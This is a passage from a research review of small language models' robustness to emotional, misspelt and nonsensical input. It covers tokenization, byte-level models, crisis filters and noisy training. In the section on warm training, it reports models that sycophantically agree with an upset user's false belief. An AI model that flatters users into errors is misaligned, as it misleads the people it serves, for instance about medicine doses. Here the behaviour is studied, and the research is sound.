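Zhao, Yang and colleagues also tried rewriting whole problems, and Qwen3-14B's score fell to between 86.7% and 92.7%. They attribute the drop to the paraphrasing rather than the emotion. The versions that expressed surprise had the lowest scores on all four models in this test, although surprise was one of the mildest emotions in *TEMPER*. Some of those rewrites may have damaged the problems.

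Rewriting the emotional problems in neutral language before the model answered them recovered most of the loss. Llama 3.2 1B did even better on the neutral versions than on the originals, so some of the gain probably came from simpler wording. For example, the neutral version of the Elvis problem has 35 words, while the original has 46. The rewriting program was based on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is too large for many phones. Telling models to ignore emotional language was less reliable. It helped two of the eight models tested and made the drop larger for five.

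### Dramatic wording in medical messages

The style of a medical question can affect whether a model tells someone to see a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each one in nine ways, such as by adding typos or dramatic language, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Llama 3 8B, Palmyra-Med 20B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 answered every version three times.

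Llama 3 8B also labelled all the replies, its own included, by whether they advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a medical resource such as a test. Because a model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same, the researchers subtracted that normal variation. The remaining changes in the advice about managing at home were, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice that changed | Patients wrongly told to manage at home |
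|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect and often led to less care. However, Llama 3 8B wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions, so it may have changed the meaning of some messages. A simple program added the typos, exclamation marks and capitals, so those results are better evidence that style alone matters. In a separate test with simulated conversations, typos lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 points.

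*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that a patient's writing style changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. Gourabathina and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the effect on a smaller model, such as a phone assistant, could be stronger or weaker.

### Models trained to sound warm

Training a model to be warmer, which developers might do to improve its replies to upset users, can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). The training set had 1,617 conversations, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

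The warm models made more errors on questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an average increase of 7.4 percentage points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Such agreement, called sycophancy, could be especially harmful if an upset user has misunderstood the dose of a medicine.

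To check whether any extra training would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so the warmth itself probably caused most of the loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, was the only one whose score on a general knowledge test dropped substantially, by 8.6 points. Smaller models may therefore be more fragile, although a single model is weak evidence. The researchers made every reply in the training set warmer, including factual ones. Training a small model to respond warmly only when a message expresses a feeling might do less harm, but their experiment doesn't test this.

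### Missed distress and false alarms

A model can mistake distress for noise, for example by replying to "help i cant aaaa" with a stock request to rephrase. It can also send a crisis message to someone whose cat walked over the keyboard. Reducing one error often increases the other.

Overall accuracy can hide the first error. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to identify high-risk calls labelled every call as negative. Its accuracy was 70%, even though it missed every high-risk call.

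*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) counted both kinds of error for three filters. Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages, half of them about a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. More than half of the messages had spelling, grammar or punctuation mistakes, and many used abbreviations such as "u" and "bc".

| Filter | Crises missed (of 900) | False alarms (of 900) |
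|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 523 | 1 |
| NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter filter | 217 | 220 |
| Verily's filter | 9 | 7 |

If 20 messages in every 1,000 were about a crisis, NVIDIA's filter would catch about 15 of them and raise about 240 false alarms. OpenAI's would catch about 8 and raise one false alarm. Verily's would catch almost all 20 and raise about 8 false alarms. But Verily, a health technology company, made both the filter and the test. In another collection, its filter wrongly flagged 14% of the messages that were not about a crisis.

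These results are weak evidence of how filters handle emotional sounds. Half of the test messages were about crises, and about 91% of those stated the danger directly. The other half were ordinary health messages about things like appointments and insurance. A filter could do well without deciding whether "aaaaaaa" was a joke. Indirect messages are harder. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that eight widely used models struggled to recognise indirect signs of suicidal thoughts and to give suitable support.

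Small models can do well at identifying mental health problems in text. *Beyond Scale* (2025) found them comparable to GPT-4 across six datasets. But they still make mistakes. *Menta* (2025), which presents a small model for use on phones, describes one case in which a model mistook physical pain for psychological distress, and another in which Menta classified a supportive post as suicidal behaviour.

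None of these studies shows how often a small chat model misses a short, misspelt cry for help, or how often it mistakes keyboard mash for one. A useful test would pair similar messages, such as "help i cant aaaa" and "haha i cant aaaa", and include the conversation before each one. People would also need to read the replies, because recognising a crisis doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models sometimes gave a warning and then the harmful information, and that the warning could make the reply seem more trustworthy.

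### Replying when there is no request

If a reply acknowledges a feeling and asks about its cause, the question should be easy to answer. For example, a model might respond to "Ugh" with "Bad day, or is something not working?" The user can answer in a word or ignore the question. A model that replied with a long list of coping tips would be assuming too much.

People reasonably disagree about how much feeling a reply should show. Some users find "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" comforting, while others find it false from a machine. Naming the emotion can show attention, but a wrong guess is irritating, such as "You sound angry" to someone in pain. A cautious reply can acknowledge the feeling without naming it or claiming to share it, as in "That doesn't sound good. What happened?"

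People also disagree about when an app should mention emergency help. Users may learn to ignore a crisis line if the app offers it after every "aaaargh", but an app that waits for an explicit statement of danger will miss people who can't or don't want to make one. The surrounding messages should matter more than the sound. For example, "aaaargh" after a lost video game needs no emergency number, but after "my chest hurts" it calls for urgent advice.

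The right response also depends on the device. A child who screams at a talking dinosaur may want it to roar back, but the toy should stop playing if the child then types or says "ow". On a speech aid, "aaaargh" is probably meant for someone in the room, so the device should say it aloud as typed, without correcting it to a dictionary word or answering it.

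## Why small models fail on unusual input

There is some evidence for three explanations. The tokenizer may split unusual text into token sequences that did not appear in the model's training data. The model may imitate the errors in a message because it was pre-trained to continue text in the same style. Or the right kind of reply may have been too rare in training for a small model to learn and retain.

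### Ordinary text split in unusual ways

A typo changes both the spelling of a word and the way the tokenizer splits it, so a test with typos can't show which change does the harm. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by leaving the text alone and changing only the split. The word "cat", for instance, could reach the model as "c" and "at" or as three single letters. They gave such text to three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks and measured how much of their usual performance the models retained:

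| Model | Split at random | Split into characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting is therefore only part of the cause. It lowered OLMo's performance by more than a quarter, but Qwen lost less than 7% on splits that were absent from its training. Finer splits generally did more harm. All three models did better when they wrote out an answer than when they picked an option straight away. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own reply consists of normal tokens, which give it familiar text to work from.

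A tokenizer's usual way of splitting text isn't always the best one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The model with the best ordinary scores also retained the most, and the weakest retained the least. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found the same link within a single model, OLMo 2 7B, by testing it on programming problems at successive stages of training. Its failure rate on randomly split problems fell early in pre-training and again, sharply, at instruction tuning. Its failure rate on normally split problems fell at the same points. They conclude that tolerance of odd splits comes with general ability and isn't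 a separate skill. If so, small models should tolerate odd splits less well, though this extrapolates from models with at least 7 billion parameters.

Models seem to handle split words by putting them back together. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when text arrives as single characters, the early layers combine the letters of each word into a representation of the whole word, which the model then uses to understand the text. This only works if there is a word to recover. A typo usually leaves enough letters to suggest one, but "gpsn" doesn't, so good results on split text don't reliably predict how a model handles keyboard mash.

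### How damage spreads through a model

One wrong letter can change how the tokenizer splits a whole word. A tokenizer that has learned three merges from "hug", "pug" and "pun" splits "hugs" into two tokens, but the typo "hygs" into four. Deleting "hugs" would remove two tokens and leave the neighbouring ones unchanged. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), a single changed character disturbs the token sequence far more than a missing word does. The paper reports that very different models lose performance at nearly the same rate when words are damaged, but at different rates when characters are damaged. It also reports that eight text encoders that had responded differently to noise responded almost alike after a short round of the same further training.

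Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, followed the damage through base models that are all small: four versions of GPT-2, with about 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They damaged 300 passages from Wikipedia in six ways and compared the models' output with their output for the clean passages. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2, where 0 means identical output and 1 means completely different output:

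| Damage | 5% damaged | 30% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The typo rate is per character and the wrong-word rate is per word, which makes typos look worse here by comparison than they are. If every character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a chance of $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of containing at least one error. The 0.51 for typos is therefore better compared with the 0.57 for replacing 30% of the words. On that rough comparison, a misspelt word disrupts GPT-2 about as much as a random one, even though a person could still read it.

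Model size had almost no effect on how much the output changed. With random tokens, the change was 0.18 for all six models at the 5% rate and 0.57 or 0.58 at the 30% rate. In all six models, tokens chosen to do the most harm changed the output more than random tokens in the same positions.

The layer-by-layer comparison covers only the smallest GPT-2. Wrong characters and typos changed the model's internal activity the most, while shuffled tokens left it fairly similar. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, an earlier analysis of the same model by emilyzfliu, found that with random characters, similarity to the clean run reached only about 0.7 in the early layers, even when few characters were damaged. With random or shuffled tokens, similarity was about 0.95 in those layers and fell mainly from the middle layers on, where the model combines words into a larger meaning.

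The low early similarity fits the idea that typos do their harm at the tokenizer, before the model processes the text. But typos also change the number of tokens, so the comparison often pairs a token with the wrong one from the clean text, and similarity would look low even if the model had interpreted every word correctly. This problem, which both studies mention, makes the low early figure weaker evidence than it appears.

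Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Chan and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by replacing the output of one head at a time with its output from the clean run, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. The repair generally worked best on heads that tend to copy tokens from the context into the output. The correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones, after allowing for the head's layer and strength. Copying heads could plausibly spread damage by copying the wrong tokens, but the researchers point out that the correlation doesn't prove this.

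The effect of a single typo may fade quickly. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured how far typos shift the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. About ten tokens after the typo, the shift was less than 15% of its original size. The pattern was similar in Gemma 4 E4B, which is slightly too large to count as small. The last few characters of a message matter more because the effect has no time to fade. Hitting a neighbouring key ten tokens before the end changed the model's final state by 14% of the typical difference between two prompts, while typing a slash instead of the final question mark changed it by 76%.

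### Models that read bytes

If splitting were the main problem, a model that reads single bytes should handle typos much better, since a wrong letter changes only one byte. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 14 models of about 1 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked the models easy questions in five languages, in clean and altered versions. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that some of the models kept on the altered versions. "Noise" includes typos, missing letters, wrong spaces and look-alike characters.

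| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 96% | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 93% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen3 | 86% | 84% | 74% |
| Mean of all 14 | 89% | 85% | 76% |

Reading bytes helped with spelling and grammar errors but hardly at all with English noise. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with an ordinary-sized vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest it did well because it splits a given word more consistently. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them as the same. But the TokenMonster model was less accurate on clean questions. Each language had only 40 basic questions, so differences of a point or two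 mean little.

The same study compared models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that all used the Llama tokenizer. They retained 74%, 74% and 78% on average. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size for these tests. They also note that size generally made little difference except on noise. This is consistent with the MulTypo test, where larger models did modestly better in two of the three families.

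Byte-level models process less text per training token. Over 100 billion training tokens, the byte-level model processed about 100 GB of text, while the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer processed 471 GB. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models still lag behind ordinary ones in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks.

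To avoid training from scratch, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted existing small models. In the first stage, the model learned to read bytes but still wrote tokens. In the second, it learned to write bytes too. The researchers tested both versions on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, after damaging the text in five ways, such as by repeating letters or changing their case. Since guessing gets 25% right, their robustness score is

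$$100 \times \frac{\text{damaged accuracy} - 25\%}{\text{clean accuracy} - 25\%}$$

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with tokens | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 55.4 | 53.4 |

The byte-level versions were no more robust than the originals, and the fully byte-level Qwen model was much less robust. To save computation, these models group bytes into chunks. They learned where to end each chunk from the original tokenizer and ended up relying on spaces, which made their way of splitting text fragile too. When there was a space after every letter, the model treated each letter as a chunk, and when spaces were missing, it couldn't separate the words.

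Penalising the model for ending chunks at spaces reduced the gap between clean and damaged accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5% and the robustness score dropped slightly.

Further training on damaged text helped both versions of the Llama model about equally. The original reached a robustness score of 68.7, and the byte-reading version reached 69.9. They differed most on text with a space after every letter, where the original stayed at about 47% accuracy and the byte-reading version rose from 49% to 56%. The original did slightly better on text with repeated letters. A fixed vocabulary therefore seems to limit what a small model can learn about some kinds of damage, but for most kinds in this test, the training mattered more than whether the model read bytes.

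### Training on varied splits

Developers can also keep the usual vocabulary and vary the splits during training. In BPE-dropout, the tokenizer skips each merge with a set probability, so it can split the same word in several ways. Suppose the probability is 10% and the word is "hugs", which needs two merges. The tokenizer makes both in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of cases and produces "hug" and "s". In 9% of cases it joins "u" and "g" but skips the second merge, which gives "h", "ug" and "s". In the other 10% it skips the first merge, and the word stays in single letters. A newer method splits some of the finished tokens at random.

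BPE-dropout is meant to make models more robust to rare, misspelt and unseen words, as Zheng and colleagues explain, though they used it only to produce test splits. DeepSeek used a narrow version of the idea for its V3 model, randomly splitting some tokens that contain several punctuation marks, but published no comparison with and without it. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend more research on the method because it might combine the efficiency of ordinary tokens with some of the robustness of bytes.

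None of this shows how much varied splits would help a small chat model. The method also leaves the spelling unchanged, so a model could learn that "h", "ug", "s" means "hugs" and still misread "hygs". It would not teach the model what to do when a message contains no words.

### Copying the apparent errors

The second explanation is that a model may understand the text but reply to it badly. Zheng and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on requests split into single characters. At most 32% of the base models' words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. The instruction-tuned versions wrote far more fluently, and most of the improvement came from the first stage of tuning, which used pairs of requests and replies.

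The base models' errors were not simply failures to read the text. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat a word split into letters, the base version succeeded 91% of the time and the tuned version 92%. They then showed each version a correctly spelled word split into letters next to a genuine misspelling, and asked which was misspelt. The base version was right 48% of the time and the tuned version 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both versions seem to have detected spelling errors that weren't there, but only the base version copied them.

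The researchers' experiments with Llama 3.2 1B show which part of instruction tuning makes the difference. After normal tuning, 79% of the words in the model's replies were on the list of common words. Changes to the tuning had these effects:

- When the requests counted towards the training error as well as the replies, the model stayed fluent.
- When the words "Question" and "Answer" replaced the usual chat markers, it also stayed fluent.
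- When nothing marked where the request ended and the reply began, the share of common words fell to 7%.
- When the researchers kept the markers but cut each reply in two and used its first part as the request, the share was 18%.

The last result shows that markers alone aren't enough. In that version, the text after the marker always continued the text before it, so the model still learned to continue in the same style. To stop imitating, it needed both a marker at the start of the reply and examples in which the reply is a separate piece of writing.

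This is good evidence about fluency in a model small enough for a phone, but it doesn't show that the model's answers were correct. The text was also ordinary English split into letters, not random keystrokes. A tuned model that answers "asdkj" with a polite question about a cancelled booking probably isn't imitating the message, because the reply copies nothing from it.

Instruction tuning doesn't remove copying completely, though. In Eshra and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that kept repeating a Korean character was instruction-tuned.

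### Rare tasks and limited room

The third explanation is that unusual input is too rare in training for small models to learn how to handle it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines why a small model can miss something in its training data no matter how long it trains.

They start from a standard formula for a language model's average prediction error, or loss:

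$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves the middle one unchanged. With their $\alpha$ of 0.46, cutting the parameters to a quarter makes the middle term about 1.9 times as large. The formula may not hold for unlimited data, so Huang and colleagues treat it only as a reason to look for what small models fail to learn.

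They looked first in a simplified model that learns many mathematical tasks at once. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and some features matter more than others. The model can store only $N$ features, a number called its width, and all the tasks share that space. The researchers proved that the best use of the space follows a simple ranking. The utility of feature $j$ of task $k$ is

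$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task appears in training and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's weight, meaning how much of the task's error it removes. A model of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. The error left on a task is the sum of the weights of the features that didn't fit.

Suppose a model has three tasks to learn. The numbers are invented, and each task's weights add up to 1:

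| Task | Frequency | Feature weights | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an ordinary question | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.630, 0.225, 0.045 |
| Translate a sentence | 0.09 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.054, 0.027, 0.009 |
| Ask what random keystrokes meant | 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.008, 0.002 |

A model of width 4 keeps the features with utilities 0.630, 0.225, 0.054 and 0.045. It answers ordinary questions perfectly, leaves 40% of the error on translation, and learns nothing about keystrokes. The main keystroke feature would remove 80% of the error on its task, more than any other feature in the table. But it ranks seventh in utility because the task is rare, so a model needs a width of at least 7 to keep it.

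Complex tasks are at a disadvantage too. If a task's weight is spread over many features, each feature has low utility, so a narrow model will miss most of them even if the task is fairly common.

Huang and colleagues checked the theory by training models of different widths on 32 tasks. The errors matched the prediction, and wider models gained most on the rarer tasks. Training ten times as long didn't improve the results. The small models could have learned any single task alone, so the limit came from the competition between tasks.

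### Learning a rare task and losing it again

The ranking describes a model at the end of training. During training, a small model briefly learns from a rare example, then loses what it learned. In the invented example, a batch of keystrokes pushes the model of width 4 towards the keystroke feature. To make room, the model gives up part of the smallest feature for ordinary questions, which has a utility of 0.045, because losing that one does the least harm. The next batches are full of ordinary questions, which restore that feature, so the model has to start over when keystrokes appear again.

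A wider model avoids this because common tasks stop pushing once it has learned them. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on the strength of that push:

$$\lVert G \rVert \le 2\sqrt{u_{max}\,\delta}$$

Here $G$ is the push from the common tasks, $u_{max}$ is their highest utility, and $\delta$ is the total utility of their features that the model hasn't yet learned. Suppose the first two tasks are the common ones and the model has used all its width on their best features. At width 4, the unlearned features have utilities of 0.027 and 0.009, so $\delta$ is 0.036 and the limit is about 0.30. The limit falls to about 0.15 at width 5, and to zero at width 6, where the model has learned all the common tasks' features. A seventh slot would therefore be free for keystrokes.

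The researchers tested the forgetting directly. They withheld a rare task for a number of training steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that every model saw the same number of examples. Narrow models learned the task from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide models retained enough to build on. The longer the gap between batches, the worse the narrow models performed the task at the end.

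They then looked for the same pattern in real language models. They pre-trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added examples of two artificial tasks. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden numerical value. The models had to compare two of these tokens in one task and do modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, in the other. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, and the researchers kept half of the possible pairs for testing.

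The larger models learned the rare tasks much better, and each model learned frequent tasks before rare ones. On modular addition, only the larger models that had seen frequent examples learned to solve pairs that weren't in their training data. A model that received 100 examples at once every 100 batches learned the comparison task less well than one that received a single example in every batch, although the total was the same.

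Huang and colleagues also measured whether training on ordinary text interfered with the comparison task. They compared the direction in which each batch of text moved the model's parameters with the direction that would improve the task. A similarity of zero means that the two don't affect each other. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero and varied little. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters that the task relied on.

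### From arithmetic to random keystrokes

The tasks that Huang and colleagues added were arithmetic, so applying these results to nonsense input is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one for keyboard mash. In most training data, questions followed by helpful answers are very common, while messages such as "gpsn" followed by a request for clarification are probably rare. A small model that has learned only the common pattern will answer any message as if it were a question, even a string with no question in it.

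The theory fits misspelt questions less well. It assumes that tasks share no features, but a model answering "Waht is teh captial of Frnace" uses almost everything it learned from answering the correct version. Only reading the typos is new. Rarity should therefore harm a model's response to keyboard mash more than its understanding of typos, but no study has yet compared the two in the same small models.

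LFM3-1.7B was also trained on far more data for its size, about 13,000 tokens per parameter compared with at most 210 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Huang and colleagues did not test models trained for that long. Their theory implies that more of the same data wouldn't help once a model's width is full, but a phone model may still have learned responses that were too rare for the OLMo models to pick up.

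Huang and colleagues note that developers can often use later training to teach a small model what it failed to learn in pre-training. Llama 3.2 3B may have done so much better than the slightly larger Phi-4 Mini on the health hallucination tests because its training included suitable refusals more often.

A direct test would repeat the OLMo runs with random keystrokes and requests for clarification in place of the arithmetic. If the explanation is right, the smallest models should learn to ask what the user meant only when such examples are common, and should forget it when the examples come in widely spaced bursts. In the theory, a model can keep a feature if either the feature becomes more frequent or the model becomes wider. If keystrokes made up 6% of the invented training data instead of 1%, replacing some ordinary questions, their main feature would have a utility of 0.048 and a model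 of width 4 would keep it. It would displace the smallest feature for ordinary questions, so the model would answer those slightly less well.

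## Training on noisy questions with clean answers

If small models handle unusual input badly because their training data contains little of it, one remedy is to add more. Noisy training does this by deliberately including damaged or nonsensical text in the data. Developers usually damage the question and leave the answer clean.

The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Models fail on unusual input because they have seen too little of it.
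2. The noise that developers manufacture resembles what people actually type.
3. A small model can retain what it learns from the noisy examples.
4. The gain on unusual input outweighs any loss on ordinary input.

Artificial noise doesn't have to imitate real mistakes perfectly, as long as training on it also helps models handle real ones. Most experiments on noisy training test either this transfer or how the gains compare with the losses.

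### Noise as regularisation

The idea is older than language models. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that adding a little random noise to a neural network's inputs during training works like penalising the network for being too sensitive to small changes in those inputs. This is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

The simplest case is a model that multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$ to predict a target $t$. If training adds noise $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is

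$$E\left[(w(x+\varepsilon)-t)^2\right] = (wx-t)^2 + w^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the error without noise. The second term grows with the weight, so training produces a smaller weight, and the prediction then changes less when the input changes.

Suppose $x$ is 1, $t$ is 2 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The best weight is 2 without noise and 1.6 with it. Changing the weight from 2 to 1.6 lowers the average error on noisy inputs from 1.0 to 0.8 but raises the error on the clean input from 0 to 0.16. A network with many weights has more ways to avoid this increase, but it could still lose some accuracy on clean input.

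Bishop's result concerns small changes to numbers, but text can't be changed by such small amounts. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and can reverse the meaning of a message. The result is therefore a reason to try noisy training on text, but it doesn't guarantee that the training will work.

### Early results in translation and tagging

In one of the first attempts with text, Heigold and colleagues trained separate models on clean text, scrambled words, swapped letters and replaced letters. The models either translated sentences or labelled the grammatical form of each word. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that all of them did noticeably worse on kinds of noise they had not been trained on.

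In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) came to a similar conclusion with real spelling errors, some from Wikipedia's edit history. Training on artificial noise did not help their translation models handle the real errors. Training on the real errors did, but it made the models worse at translating clean text.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. Training on artificial noise substantially improved the translation of text with real errors and did little harm on clean text. They deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters, and concluded that deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used, were essential. Swaps and replacements don't change a word's length, so the earlier failure may have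 come from leaving out errors that do, rather than from using artificial noise.

Later researchers tried to make the noise more realistic or to teach models more explicitly to correct it. Namysl and colleagues used a table of probabilities to choose each error, so "spell" could become "smpell". Passban and colleagues trained a translation model to write its translation and then the correct spelling of the damaged word.

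Sperduti and Moreo point out that any such training covers some kinds of misspelling too heavily and misses others, because there are too many possible errors to include. They also note that few new methods have appeared since large language models became common, probably because experiments on these models are expensive.

### Transfer to unseen noise

Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, tested transfer in models small enough for a phone. The models had to find the word in a Bangla news sentence that signals an event, and say which of 40 types of event it was. One version of each model trained only on clean news text. Another also trained on automatic transcripts of television news, which contain real speech-recognition errors. The researchers then tested both versions on simulated typing errors, which neither had trained on. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100:

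| Model (parameters) | Clean text, clean training | Clean text, mixed training | Typing errors, clean training | Typing errors, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 52.3 | 59.1 | 45.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 54.6 | 56.4 | 48.4 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 60.6 | 65.6 | 53.7 | 59.1 |
| BanglaBERT Large (335 million) | 68.9 | 68.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R Large (550 million) | 70.6 | 71.2 | 61.4 | 62.3 |

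The three small language models gained between 3.6 and 5.5 points on text with typing errors. But the mixed training set had nearly twice as many sentences, and the models also improved on clean text, so much of the gain may have come from the extra examples. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of clean sentences instead. Retention rose from 89% to 92% for Llama 3.2 1B but fell slightly, from 86% to 85%, for the smaller Gemma model.

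BanglaBERT and XLM-R are encoders, which label the words in a text and don't write replies. Most of what they learned from mixed training was specific to speech transcripts. Their scores rose by 11 to 12 points on transcripts but by at most about 2 points on typing errors.

Tao and colleagues compared two broader kinds of noise, damaged characters and damaged word sequences. They measured how much the noise changed a language model's prediction of the next token, where 0 means no change. With 10% of characters replaced, the average change fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after training on either kind of noise, which suggests that training on damaged word sequences transfers well to damaged characters. However, they report no comparison with models given the same extra training on clean text, so the extra training itself may explain some of the improvement. More stable predictions also aren't necessarily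 more accurate.

Their results for embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers for tasks such as search, look more like those of the Bangla encoders. Training a 110-million-parameter model on damaged characters helped it only with damaged characters. Training it on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise helped about as much with damaged characters and kept it robust to missing words.

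### A large experiment with damaged instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran one of the most detailed tests of noisy questions with clean answers, though they included no small model. They instruction-tuned base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 122,806 pairs of instructions and answers. They damaged the instructions in six ways:

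- deleting small words such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words at random
- replacing a quarter of the words with others that the language model BERT predicted from the context
- inserting extra words that BERT predicted, about one for every four in the original
- putting a typo in a quarter of the words

They made five versions of the training set, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions were noisy, split equally among the six kinds of noise. They damaged only the instruction, such as "Translate the sentence into French", and left the text to translate and the answer clean.

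The researchers then damaged the instructions of standard tests in the same six ways, so the results can't show whether the training helps with other kinds of noise. The table gives scores when every test instruction was damaged. MMLU covers general knowledge. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering them.

| Model and test | No tuning | Clean tuning | Half-noisy tuning | Fully noisy tuning |
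|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 72B, MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B, BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

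Most differences between clean and noisy tuning are under one point, about the size of the variation between runs. Llama 70B gained 1.4 points on MMLU, but Llama 8B's scores barely changed on either test.

The only large difference was for Qwen 7B on BIG-Bench Hard, where half-noisy tuning beat clean tuning by 4.2 points. But the untuned model scored as well as the half-noisy one. Clean tuning had made the model worse at damaged instructions, and the noise seems to have prevented that loss rather than added a skill. The benefit disappeared when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. It then scored 43.2 after clean tuning and 41.9 after half-noisy tuning.

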